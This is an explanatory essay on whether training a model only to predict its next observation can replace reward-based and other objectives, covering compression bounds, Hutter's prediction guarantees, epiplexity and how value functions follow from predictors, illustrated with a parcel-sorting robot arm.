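# Can Predicting the Next Observation Replace Other Training Objectives?

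## The claim and the terms needed to state it

In next-observation prediction, a machine-learning model receives a record of everything so far and outputs a probability for each thing that could come next. Training adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to what did come next. Large language models are first trained this way, to predict short pieces of text. Some researchers think that a single model trained only to predict its next observation, in a rich enough environment, would develop skills, plans, estimates of how well things are going and the ability to imitate human behaviour fairly well, so nobody would have to train it for anything else.

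### A robot arm and its log

Suppose a robot arm sorts parcels into bins. Ten times a second, a computer logs the command sent to the arm's motors, the camera frame that follows, and a number that is 1 if a parcel has just landed in the right bin and 0 if not. A model receives the log up to some moment and is trained only to predict the next entry.

An observation is whatever the model receives at one step, including the command, the frame and the number. The command is also an action, and the number is a reward, a signal that measures success at the task. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The recorded policy is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the commands in the log. It might come from one human operator with a joystick or several operators with different habits.

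An agent usually cares about what its rewards add up to. The return at time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones usually counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward from now has about 39% of the weight of the first. A value function gives the expected return from each situation if the agent follows a given policy. Richard Sutton, a founder of research on learning from reward, explained the idea with chess in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Every reward in chess is zero until the game ends, but a good player can sense throughout who is ahead, and that sense is a value function. So the next reward is easy to predict on almost every move, even though the value is hard to work out.

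The r in the formula doesn't have to be a reward. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses the same sum for the sensors of a water treatment plant, replacing the reward with each sensor's reading. The temperature of the arm's motors has a value function in the same sense.

Log loss penalizes a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. In base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the next entry in the log a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit; at 1/8 it is 3 bits, and near 1 it is almost 0. The training is self-supervised because the data already contains the correct answer, the next entry, so no human has to label anything.

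Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model so that its own actions earn more reward. Usually, the model controls the arm, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward. Offline RL uses a fixed log instead, but it still searches the log for better actions, whereas a model trained for prediction would only predict which action came next.

A world model, finally, is a model that predicts how observations will change, usually given the actions taken. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists this dependence on actions among the properties that separate a world model from predictive models in general. The parcel predictor includes one. Write h for the log so far, a for the next command, o for the next frame and r for the next reward. By the rules of probability,

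P(a, o, r | h) = P(a | h) × P(o, r | h, a).

The first factor on the right is the recorded policy, and the second is a world model that also covers rewards. A model that predicts whole log entries perfectly has both factors right, at least for the commands that occur in the log.

### Containment, extraction and replacement

The strong view circulated for some years as a claim about text. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog post critical of the view, describes the reasoning behind it. The correct continuation of "5 + 4 =" is "9", so a model that predicts text well enough must learn arithmetic. By the same logic, someone could type the opening words of a solution to an unsolved problem, and a good enough predictor would finish it. For the parcel arm, the equivalent is to train the predictor, connect its predicted commands to the motors and expect the arm to sort parcels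 well.

That reasoning conflates three claims that can be true or false separately. The containment claim is that the predictor's probabilities determine the quantity of interest, such as the value of a situation. The extraction claim is that someone can also obtain that quantity from the predictor with reasonable effort. The replacement claim, the strongest of the three, is that prediction is the only objective needed to produce a capable agent.

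The first claim can hold while the last fails. Suppose the operator chose at random between two grips, using a fast one for 90% of parcels and a slow one for 10%. The fast grip got the parcel into the right bin 20% of the time and the slow grip 80% of the time. A perfect predictor has learned these probabilities, which determine the expected reward per parcel: 0.2 for the fast grip, 0.8 for the slow grip, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 for the recorded policy. But if its predicted commands drive the motors, the arm uses the fast grip nine times out of ten and also averages 0.26. To average 0.8, something has to compare the grips and always choose the slow one. Log loss penalises that choice, because the operator usually used the fast grip.

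Defenders of the strong view can reply that picking the larger of two numbers takes no training, so prediction was still the only training objective. That is fair for two grips, but the instruction to pick the larger number is still an objective, and somebody has to supply it. Real tasks also involve long sequences of movements, and finding the best sequence means searching an enormous number of candidates. If the search takes little compute, a weaker form of the replacement claim still holds, with prediction used for training and a simple rule for choosing. If it takes a lot, people will want to train a policy to avoid the search, and RL is the standard way to do that.

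A model can contain information that is very hard to extract. For example, a chess model that perfectly predicts the next position after any legal move, and the result when a game ends, determines the value of the opening position under best play. But no computer could find that value by following every line of play to its end.

The most confident statements are about containment. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that predicting the next piece of text forces a model to compress and keep all the predictively useful information in the data, with no way to cheat the objective. It concedes that a model may still do this through memorised fragments and surface correlations. This matters for extraction, because two models that predict equally well can differ greatly in how usable their internal representations are.

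### Where the idea comes from

The parcel predictor closely resembles ONE, a design described in *One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018). ONE is a single recurrent neural network, meaning that it feeds its own activity back into itself and so has a memory. At each step it receives sensory input such as video, reward signals that can include negative ones from pain sensors, and optionally a code for the current goal. It outputs an action, and extra output units predict the next input and the next rewards. Schmidhuber's earlier designs, going back to 1990, used one network to predict the world and another to control the agent; ONE merges them.

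Training alternates between two phases. In the first, a copy of ONE learns a new task by trial and error, through RL or artificial evolution, until it succeeds or runs out of time. In the second, which Schmidhuber compares to dreaming, the original network trains on stored records without acting. It learns to reproduce the actions from the successful trials and to predict the observations from every trial, including the failures. Imitating a stored record is much easier than finding a good behaviour by trial and error, so the design separates the phases and leaves as much of the learning as possible to the second.

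Schmidhuber took a position on each of the three claims, though not in those words. On containment, he wrote that knowledge of cumulative reward is in principle "already implicitly present" in a network that has learned to predict only the next reward. On extraction, he was more cautious and proposed extra outputs that predict cumulative reward directly. He said these would be redundant, but that later control learning might benefit from them. He rejected replacement because, without a teacher, a network has to learn reward-maximising behaviour by trial and error. He added that this learning may profit from good predictions but does not essentially depend on them.

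The containment remark needs qualifying because, in its simplest version, ONE minimises squared error, which pushes a prediction towards the average of what might happen. If the parcel will slide either left or right, the average frame shows a blur in the middle, which never occurs and cannot be used to work out later rewards. Log loss requires a separate probability for each outcome, which is why the strong view is usually stated in terms of probabilities. Schmidhuber's report presents a design and an argument but no experiments, so it does not show how much the dreaming phase would contribute in practice.

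Results from predicting text made the idea popular. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-2, criticised the usual practice of building a dataset and an objective for every task. OpenAI trained models of several sizes only to predict web text and tested them on reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering without training them on those tasks. Larger models generally scored higher. In 2020 the writer Gwern generalised from results like these in the essay *scaling hypothesis*, which suggested that intelligence might be just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a related argument in terms of compression.

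An early critic accepted much of this but objected to the last step. *larger language models may disappoint you* points out that a result about the limit of perfect prediction does not show when a real model will get close enough to matter. Enthusiasts at the time had little evidence on that question beyond the fact that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2. Language models have improved enormously since, but much of the improvement came after labs added RL to training, so their success does not by itself support the replacement claim. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* notes that the people who once expected everything from scaling up text prediction have moved, without quite saying so, to scaling up RL or something else.

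Robotics and agent research in 2026 also mostly treats prediction as one component of a system. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) says that a world model "does not, by itself, constitute a policy or controller", and that completing a physical task requires a further mechanism for planning or control. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of ability. A model may produce plausible futures without correctly showing how an action would change them, and it may show those changes correctly without improving decisions.

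The systems themselves have the same structure. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), an agent first learns to predict, partly by log loss on rewards, and then trains a separate policy by RL on futures generated by the predictor. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, proposes a similar split between prediction and policy learning for robots and laboratory science, where each real trial is expensive. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) catalogues language agents that use prediction as a side objective for the policy, as a stage before RL, or as a way to preview candidate actions that a second model then scores. These designs are good evidence of what engineers find practical but weaker evidence of what is possible, because few engineers have a reason to leave out a reward signal they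 already have.

### The rival: reward as the only objective

An opposite thesis also relies on a single objective, maximising reward. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that one can understand intelligence and its abilities as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". Those abilities include perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation. Prediction is then a means of earning reward. For example, an arm that must place parcels well in a changing warehouse will have to learn how parcels move, because it cannot earn much reward otherwise. The strong view of prediction holds the reverse, that good action results from having a good model.

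The two theses conflict less directly than their slogans suggest. When the psychologist Stephen Hanson complained in the AIhub interview that the paper had too little about models, Sutton answered that reward is enough for the problem, "not for the solution", and that an agent needs a model to get reward. Someone could accept that reward defines the arm's purpose and still train it almost entirely by prediction. Sutton would not recommend learning only from human text, because he thinks a model trained that way cannot gain new knowledge from its own experience.

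The claim in *Reward is Enough* also differs from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Sutton's hypothesis is about what goals are and implies nothing about how to train an agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, rather than judging it simply true or false.

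One objection to the reward thesis favours prediction. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent which has only ever observed one reward number has no basis for adapting when the goal changes. Suppose the warehouse owner decides that not dropping parcels now matters more than sorting many of them. An arm trained only on the old reward may have to learn again by trial and error. If the camera frames show the dropped parcels, a predictor of the whole log has already been learning about drops, and its probabilities already give an estimate of how often each grip would cause one. Vamplew and colleagues conclude instead that agents should maximise several rewards at once. A rich predictor still has information that a pure reward-maximiser may lack, but choosing the new behaviour again requires an objective from outside the predictor.

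### What could settle the matter

Mathematics can settle containment, because the question is whether one set of probabilities determines another quantity. It can also show where containment fails, for instance with actions that the log never records. But theorems usually assume a perfect or nearly perfect predictor, and give little information about what a finite network learns from finite data. Experiments in small artificial worlds help with that, and are the cleanest tests of extraction, because the experimenter knows the true rules and can compare the correct value or state with what a simple measurement recovers from inside the network.

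Experiments on agents that learn from recordings of games and robots test replacement more directly, since researchers can train one model to predict and another to maximise reward on the same data, then compare their scores. Language models offer scale that no laboratory world can match, but with less control, because companies change the data, the size and the training method together. The most informative comparisons therefore take one base model (a language model trained only to predict text) and test it before and after RL. Studies of human behaviour can show whether a predictor of people reproduces their choices in new situations, and whether learning from people limits a model to what people can do. Evidence from brains is the hardest to use, because brains both predict constantly and respond to reward, and an experimenter cannot remove one and raise an otherwise identical animal with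 the other. Brains can still show that a capable learner may combine the two.

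## What compression guarantees about prediction

The mathematical case for next-observation prediction starts with file compression. Any model that gives probabilities to the next observation can be used to compress a file to a size almost exactly equal to the model's log loss on that file. Closely related mathematics limits how many errors an ideal predictor can make and how much those errors can harm someone who acts on its predictions.

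### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Arithmetic coding turns a message into a single number between 0 and 1. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first observations, giving each a share equal to its probability under the model. It keeps the share of the observation that occurred, divides that share in the same way for the second observation, and continues to the end of the message. Then it writes enough binary digits to identify the final interval.

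Suppose the parcel-sorting arm reports "idle", "moving" or "gripping" once a second, and a crude model always gives these reports probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The message "idle, moving, gripping, idle" narrows the interval as follows:

| Observation | Probability | Interval kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| moving | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 2 |
| gripping | 1/4 | 0.34375 to 0.375 | 2 |
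| idle | 1/2 | 0.34375 to 0.359375 | 1 |

The last interval is 1/64 wide. The six digits 010110 identify it, because every binary fraction that begins 0.010110 lies inside it. The model's total log loss is also six bits. A receiver who has the same model and knows the message contains four observations can repeat the divisions and recover the message. A better model might have learned that the arm usually grips after moving, and given "gripping" a probability of 1/2 at that point. The last interval would then be twice as wide, and five digits would be enough.

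In general, the code for a message x₁…xₙ has a length in bits of about

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁),

with at most two extra bits of rounding for the whole message. Compression therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's probabilities, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, and training a model to reduce log loss is the same thing as training it to compress.

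A compressor can be used as a predictor by assigning higher probability to continuations it can store in fewer bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, tried this with a standard file compressor. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) calls that construction a heuristic and proves that good next-item predictors are formally equivalent to good monotone compressors, a restricted kind of compressor.

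In their better-known experiment, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress pictures and speech. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the method saves space only on enormous amounts of data. But they show that a language model can pick up patterns in unfamiliar kinds of data as it reads them.

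*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) later found a nearly linear relation between how well language models compress text and how well they score on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls it a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. But a correlation across models doesn't establish that compression produced the ability, because bigger models with better data compress better and also score higher on the tests.

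### How fast an ideal predictor learns

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data at once. Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives a general version. Call the true source of the observations μ. It may be partly random, and the predictor doesn't know it. Take a list of candidate sources that includes μ, and give each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. The predictor uses the weighted average of their probabilities:

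ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ).

After each observation, the candidates that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. Setting w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) includes every computable source and still favours simple ones. Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

The main guarantee is that the total log loss of ξ exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the message is. Since μ is one of the terms in the sum, ξ assigns every message at least w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns it, and taking logarithms gives this bound. In terms of compression, someone could send the program for μ in K(μ) bits and then use μ to encode the message.

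If the source is deterministic, this also limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the predictor's favourite guess is wrong, the observation that did occur had a probability of at most 1/2 and so cost at least one bit. The total cost is at most K(μ) bits, so the predictor makes at most K(μ) mistakes, ever. For random sources, the theorem limits the squared errors in the probabilities, added up over all steps t and all possible observations x:

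Σₜ E Σₓ (μ(x | past) − ξ(x | past))² ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

E is the average over the pasts that μ produces. If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693. The predicted probability of a given observation is then off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 69,300 steps on average, which is less than two hours of the parcel arm's log at ten entries a second. If the shortest program has a million bits, the limit is about 80 days.

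These are upper limits, so the predictor may learn faster, but no method could improve on them much in general. If every sequence of n binary observations is possible, then for any deterministic predictor there is at least one sequence on which it gets all n observations wrong.

### From log loss to other losses

People usually want predictions in order to decide something. In Hutter's example, someone decides each day whether to carry an umbrella or wear sunglasses, with these losses:

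| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p with the umbrella and p with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is the better choice once p exceeds 1/8. Suppose one person applies this rule to the probabilities from ξ and another applies it to the true ones from μ. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, their expected total losses satisfy

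L(ξ) − L(μ) ≤ 2D + 2√(L(μ) · D), where D ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

D is the expected total excess log loss of ξ over μ, measured in nats (1 nat ≈ 1.44 bits). Suppose K(μ) is 1,000 bits and the person who knows μ loses 0.1 per decision on average. Over a million decisions, the person relying on ξ loses at most 0.018 more per decision on average. Over a hundred million decisions, that limit falls to 0.0017.

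This is the strongest theorem in favour of prediction as a general objective, because the predictor learns without using the table of losses. A commuter, a farmer and an insurer can all use the same predictor without retraining it. Part of the result applies to ordinary neural networks. If any predictor's expected excess log loss at one step is d, in the same units as D, then a decision based on it has an expected loss at most √(2d) above the best possible.

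The theorem requires that decisions do not affect the data, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. A robot arm doesn't meet this requirement, because its grip changes what its camera will record next. Hutter excludes such cases and leaves them to the theory of acting agents. The guarantee therefore covers an observer who bets on whether the parcel arm will succeed, but not the arm's own decisions. To apply the theorem, someone also has to supply the table of losses.

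The number of rounds needed to guarantee a profit also depends on the size of the advantage. Hutter describes a betting game in which a dealer throws one of two dice, chosen by a hidden rule. A player who knew the rule would make a third of a dollar per round on stakes of three dollars. The bound guarantees that a player using ξ will be in profit after about 229 rounds for each bit in the description of the game. The number is large because the advantage is small compared with the randomness of the dice. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of rounds.

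### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever applied the compression argument to neural networks in an August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, summarized in *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization*. For learning from labelled examples, a theorem guarantees that a model will make few errors on new examples from the same source if it makes few errors on its training data and has fewer adjustable degrees of freedom than training examples. Sutskever wanted a similar reason to expect learning from unlabelled data to work, where a model is trained to do one thing, such as predict the next word, but the user wants it to do another.

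Let X be a large file of unlabelled data and Y a file of data for the task. A good compressor C can store the two together in less space than separately:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y).

The saving measures the structure the two files share. The best conceivable compressor finds the shortest program that outputs the data. Its result is at most a fixed number of bits longer than that of any computable compressor C, because its program can include a copy of C. If the program can also read X, its length K(Y | X) accounts for everything in X that helps compress Y. Sutskever remarked that someone with such a compressor could sleep soundly, knowing that nobody had got more out of the unlabelled data.

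In practice, it is hard to condition a network on a whole dataset. But K(X, Y) equals K(X) + K(Y | X) apart from a small logarithmic term, so compressing X and Y together captures the same shared structure. Training one network to minimise log loss on all the available data approximates this joint compression. In Sutskever's account, training searches through a limited class of programs, and a larger network widens that class.

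Sutskever cited iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model trained to predict the next pixel of an image, as evidence from outside text. As its predictions improved, a simple linear classifier became more accurate at naming the object in a picture from the network's internal activity. This supports the extraction claim as well as the containment claim. But Sutskever acknowledged that the theory does not explain why such a simple classifier works, and said that the analogy with the ideal compressor was "very clearly not universally applicable". The ideal compressor considers all programs afresh, whereas training adjusts one network a little at a time, so early data can have lasting effects.

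The argument is weakest when Y is small. If X has a trillion observations and Y has a thousand, a compressor that missed everything they share would still produce a file almost as small as that of an ideal compressor, which misses nothing. A real network always misses something, and its total log loss doesn't show what it missed.

### What the bounds leave out

Nobody can run the universal predictor. A computer can approximate it ever more closely, but there is no way to know in advance how long a given accuracy will take. The bound of √(2d) applies to real networks, but engineers rarely know d. They can measure a network's log loss, which is the sum of d and the unpredictability of the source. A video model with a log loss of 1,000 bits per frame may be almost perfect or missing a great deal.

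The guarantees also apply only to the sequence the predictor is given. A past with a probability of one in a billion adds almost nothing to the expected error, however bad the predictions that follow it. If the operator of the parcel arm never throws a parcel, a predictor can be completely wrong about what throwing one would do without increasing its log loss.

Even within familiar data, log loss measures how many bits a fact saves, which may have little to do with how important the fact is. Suppose a small mark on each parcel determines which of two bins is correct. The operator can't see the mark and uses the two bins equally often. One parcel lands every ten seconds, or every 100 frames. A model that reads the mark can predict whether a parcel is about to earn a reward, while a model that doesn't can only assign a probability of 1/2. So the mark saves one bit per parcel, or 0.01 bits per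 frame. Suppose also that learnable visual detail, such as the texture of the cardboard and the flicker of the lamps, saves 50 bits per frame.

The detail saves 1.8 million bits an hour and the mark saves 360, so if the network has room for only one of them, the detail reduces its log loss 5,000 times as much. Yet an arm could sort every parcel correctly by using the mark, and would get half of them wrong if it ignored it.

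This is consistent with Hutter's theorem. When a parcel lands, the predictor that ignores the mark falls short by a full bit, so d is 0.693 nats and √(2d) is about 1.18. That is more than the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing about bets on that parcel. To guarantee a decision within 0.01 of the best, the shortfall at that moment would have to be below 0.00007 bits. The universal predictor eventually reaches that level because its total shortfall cannot exceed K(μ) bits, whereas a network without room for the mark keeps losing 0.01 bits per frame indefinitely.

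Defenders of prediction have two good replies. First, the bits saved should be measured per unit of capacity, and a small mark may take much less capacity to learn than the texture of cardboard. If it takes less than 1/5,000 as much, a network that uses its capacity efficiently should learn the mark first. Second, the easy savings on visual detail run out, so a large enough network should eventually learn the mark. But the size required depends on the data, and the theorems don't specify it. Engineers can also get a model to learn the mark earlier by changing the objective, for example by training the model to keep only what matters for value, but then log loss on the raw observations is no longer the only objective.

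### Observers with limited computing time

Limits on computing time cause a deeper problem for the theory. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure what an observer with such a limit can learn from data. For data X and a time limit T, consider the programs P that can compute the probability of X within T, and find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is its expected log loss. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to the observer.

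Pseudorandom generators show how much the time limit can matter. These short programs expand a secret seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits. The universal predictor makes at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the generator's program and seed, perhaps a few thousand, while any fast predictor makes about half a million. Under the standard cryptographic assumption that such generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that these strings have almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for observers limited to fast programs. So an ideal compressor must find what produced the data in order to compress it, but a real one may find nothing even when the source is very simple.

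Less extreme data shows the same effect. The researchers trained networks on cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They soon predicted perfectly under rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and improved slowly under rule 54 while learning a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short, so the simplicity of a source is a poor guide to what a network will learn from it.

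A limited predictor can also learn more than the source contains. Sutskever often used the example of a murder mystery, in which predicting the culprit's name requires working out who did it. Finzi and colleagues point out that the author may have chosen the murderer first and never made that deduction. In their small version of this situation, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, and a network saw only part of the table. The network learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself, which the generating program never does. This favours the strong view and bears on whether human data limit what a model can do. But such inference can require an impractical amount of computation. When the researchers hid some of the starting cells of rule 30, the computation needed to predict well grew exponentially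 with the number of hidden cells.

More computing power can even reduce the structure a network learns. As computing power grew, networks that had to predict a later state of rule 54 in one step learned more complicated regularities, probably including moving patterns and the results of their collisions. Past a certain amount of computing power, networks that could write out the intermediate steps did better, apparently by simulating the rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. A perfect predictor of rule 54 may therefore have no internal representation of a moving pattern to extract. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon in natural data, where exact simulation would take far too much computation.

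Their chess experiment is the most direct evidence that lower log loss doesn't always mean more useful knowledge. They trained networks on the same games in two formats, one giving the moves and then the final board, the other giving the board first. The board-first format was harder to predict, because the network had to infer how the game had reached that position. After further training on new tasks, both kinds of network were equally good at chess puzzles, but the board-first networks were much better at judging how far ahead one side was. The order, which someone had to choose, changed what the networks learned, even though both formats contain the same information for an ideal observer.

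The same measurements may explain why text prediction has produced broader abilities than image prediction. Text had the highest epiplexity of the data types tested, while more than 99% of the information in a large set of small images was random to the networks. These estimates are rough, because the simpler method often gives results several times larger than the more rigorous one, though the two generally rank datasets similarly. Epiplexity also doesn't measure relevance to a particular task. Learnable cardboard texture increases it, just as a law of motion does, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a lot of structure without any of it helping with that task.

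### Kepler and the stenographer

Some philosophers question whether compression amounts to understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced them to three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have made them much shorter by copying them in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month.

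Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is the "representational shadow" of understanding. In their account, understanding something means having a model of how its parts relate. Such a model makes prediction possible, which in turn makes compression possible. But good compression isn't reliable evidence of understanding, because different compressors can exploit very different structure in the same data. A program that makes .zip files, for example, finds real patterns of repeated characters. So a language model that compresses text well may have captured facts about the world, the grammar of English, or just which words tend to occur together.

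In the Simons talk, Sutskever said that if you compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". This is compatible with the stenographer example if "really well" means close to the ideal limit, because the best compressor would use both Kepler's laws and the shorthand. A model far from that limit might have learned only the shorthand.

Capturing deeper structure is more likely to shorten the total description when the data are broad. The model's own description is counted only once, but the model can shorten the encoding of every observation it helps to predict. Kepler's laws are an efficient summary of planetary positions alone, but Newton's laws give a shorter total if the data also include moons, comets, tides and falling objects. This is a good reason for the strong view to require a rich environment, since a shortcut that works for one kind of data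 is less useful across many.

The resulting model may still be hard to use. People favour simple laws partly because they have to remember them, teach them and justify their decisions to others. Training a network only to predict imposes none of these requirements. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect such a network to reach "opaque understanding", where it predicts accurately using a model too complicated for anyone to explain.

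## How a value function follows from a predictor

A model trained only to predict the next entry in a log assigns a probability to every longer continuation of that log. If the entries include rewards, these probabilities determine the expected return of the recorded policy. This part of the containment claim is therefore a theorem. Getting this return from a real predictor is harder. An agent can also plan well with a model that predicts far less than everything.

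### From one step to a whole future

Each step in the parcel arm's log consists of a command a and then an outcome x, meaning the camera frame and the reward together. If h is the log so far, the probability of a particular future is the product of its one-step probabilities:

P(a₁, x₁, a₂, x₂, … | h) = P(a₁ | h) × P(x₁ | h, a₁) × P(a₂ | h, a₁, x₁) × …

Every future also has a return G, because its rewards are part of it. The value of the recorded policy is the average return, weighted by these probabilities:

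V(h) = Σ P(future | h) × G(future).

The formula uses only one-step probabilities, so two perfect predictors give the same value even if they work differently inside. Each future can be cut off after enough steps because discounting makes the rest negligible. At γ = 0.9, all the steps after the hundredth have less than 0.003% of the total weight.

The sum has too many terms to compute directly, since ten possible entries per step give 10¹⁰⁰ futures of 100 steps. Instead, a program can simulate one future by repeatedly drawing the next entry from the predictor's probabilities and adding it to the log until it reaches the horizon. The average return over many such runs estimates the sum. If the return is 1 in 26% of runs and 0 in the rest, about 1,900 runs give a standard error of 0.01.

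Take the earlier choice between two grips, and call the fast one left and the slow one right. Left pays 1 with probability 0.2, right with probability 0.8, and the recorded agent goes left 90% of the time. If it faces this choice again and again, with γ = 0.9, the predictor's probabilities give these values:

| Choice now | Later choices | Expected next reward | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
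| As recorded | As recorded | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Left | As recorded | 0.2 | 2.54 |
| Right | As recorded | 0.8 | 3.14 |
| Right | Always right | 0.8 | 8 |

Running the predictor unchanged gives only the first row. The lower rows come from replacing its action probabilities with those of another policy while keeping its outcome probabilities the same. Choosing the best row is a separate step.

Comparing single actions understates the possible gain. Right looks only slightly better than left, at 3.14 against 2.54, because the calculation assumes the agent returns to its earlier behavior after one good choice.

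### Predictive state representations and the missing reward

The formula uses the whole log, but a predictor can often summarise the log in a few numbers. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) showed that those numbers can themselves be predictions. It defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations, and the test's prediction as the probability that taking those actions produces those observations. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation if their current predictions determine the prediction for every other test.

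One example is a system with five positions in a row. The "float" action moves it one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if a reset happens when the system is already at that end, and 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, the probability that another reset gives 1 is 1. It falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and approaches 0.2. No fixed number of past observations is enough to predict this system exactly, because there may have been any number of floats since the last reset. But two tests are enough: whether a reset now would give 1, and whether a float followed by a reset would.

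Updating those two predictions requires a nonlinear formula. With linear formulas, the system needs five tests, one for each position. Littman and colleagues proved more generally that if a model with n hidden states can describe a system, the system needs at most n tests. A complete predictor therefore loses nothing by having no explicit hidden states, at least for predicting observations.

Early work on predictive state representations left out rewards because it studied prediction, not control. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, proved that rewards cannot always be added afterwards. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells and earns a reward for picking up a load at one end and another for delivering it to the other end. It can observe whether it is at either end or in between, but not whether it is carrying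 a load. The load doesn't affect how the agent moves, so a perfect predictor of its observations gives the same probabilities whether it is loaded or empty. The reward depends on whether the agent is loaded, so no function of those probabilities can give it.

Using the best linear approximation of the reward instead can change the task completely. Baisero and Amato fix this by making the representation predict rewards as well as observations, and the resulting optimal policies match those of the original problem. The parcel arm avoids the difficulty because its log includes the reward. But Baisero and Amato point out that rewards are often available only during training. A predictor that relied on past rewards to infer hidden facts would then lack some of its evidence once the system is in use.

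### Actions that the log rarely contains

The lower rows of the table also depend on how often the recorded agent took each action. The probability of an outcome after a given action is

P(x | h, a) = P(a, x | h) / P(a | h).

The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the operator never takes the action, this is zero divided by zero. If the operator takes it rarely, a small error in the predictor can become a large one. For example, if the predictor's probability for the action and outcome together is wrong by 0.001, the probability of the outcome given the action is wrong by about 0.01 when the operator takes that action one time in ten, and could be almost anything when the operator takes it one time in a thousand.

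How accurately the predictor can estimate an action's results depends on whether the operator tried that action in comparable situations. An agent that goes right 10% of the time will go right ten times in a row about once in ten billion attempts. This rarity doesn't matter if each choice is independent of the others, because every single right turn is then evidence about the next. But if going right gradually fills a bin, the log contains almost no information about a full one. Substituting one policy for another also assumes that no hidden cause influenced both the recorded actions and their results.

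### How small errors add up

If a predictor's probability for any event is wrong by at most 0.001 at each step, its probability for an event over n steps can be wrong by as much as 1 − 0.999ⁿ. At ten steps a second, that is about 0.1 after ten seconds and 0.45 after a minute. The error is this large if the arm has a 0.1% chance of jamming at each step and the predictor rules jams out. The predictor then gives zero probability to a jam within a minute, when the true probability is 45%.

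Training on log loss discourages this kind of error, because the loss is infinite if an event occurs that the predictor gave zero probability. The loss on a whole future is also the sum of the one-step losses. If the predictor's average excess loss is d nats per step, its probability for any event within n steps is wrong by at most √(nd/2). At d = 0.000002, the error is at most 0.001 for one step and still only 0.024 for a minute. So predicting one step at a time with log loss suits long futures better than the first calculation suggests. But this limit applies only to futures under the recorded policy.

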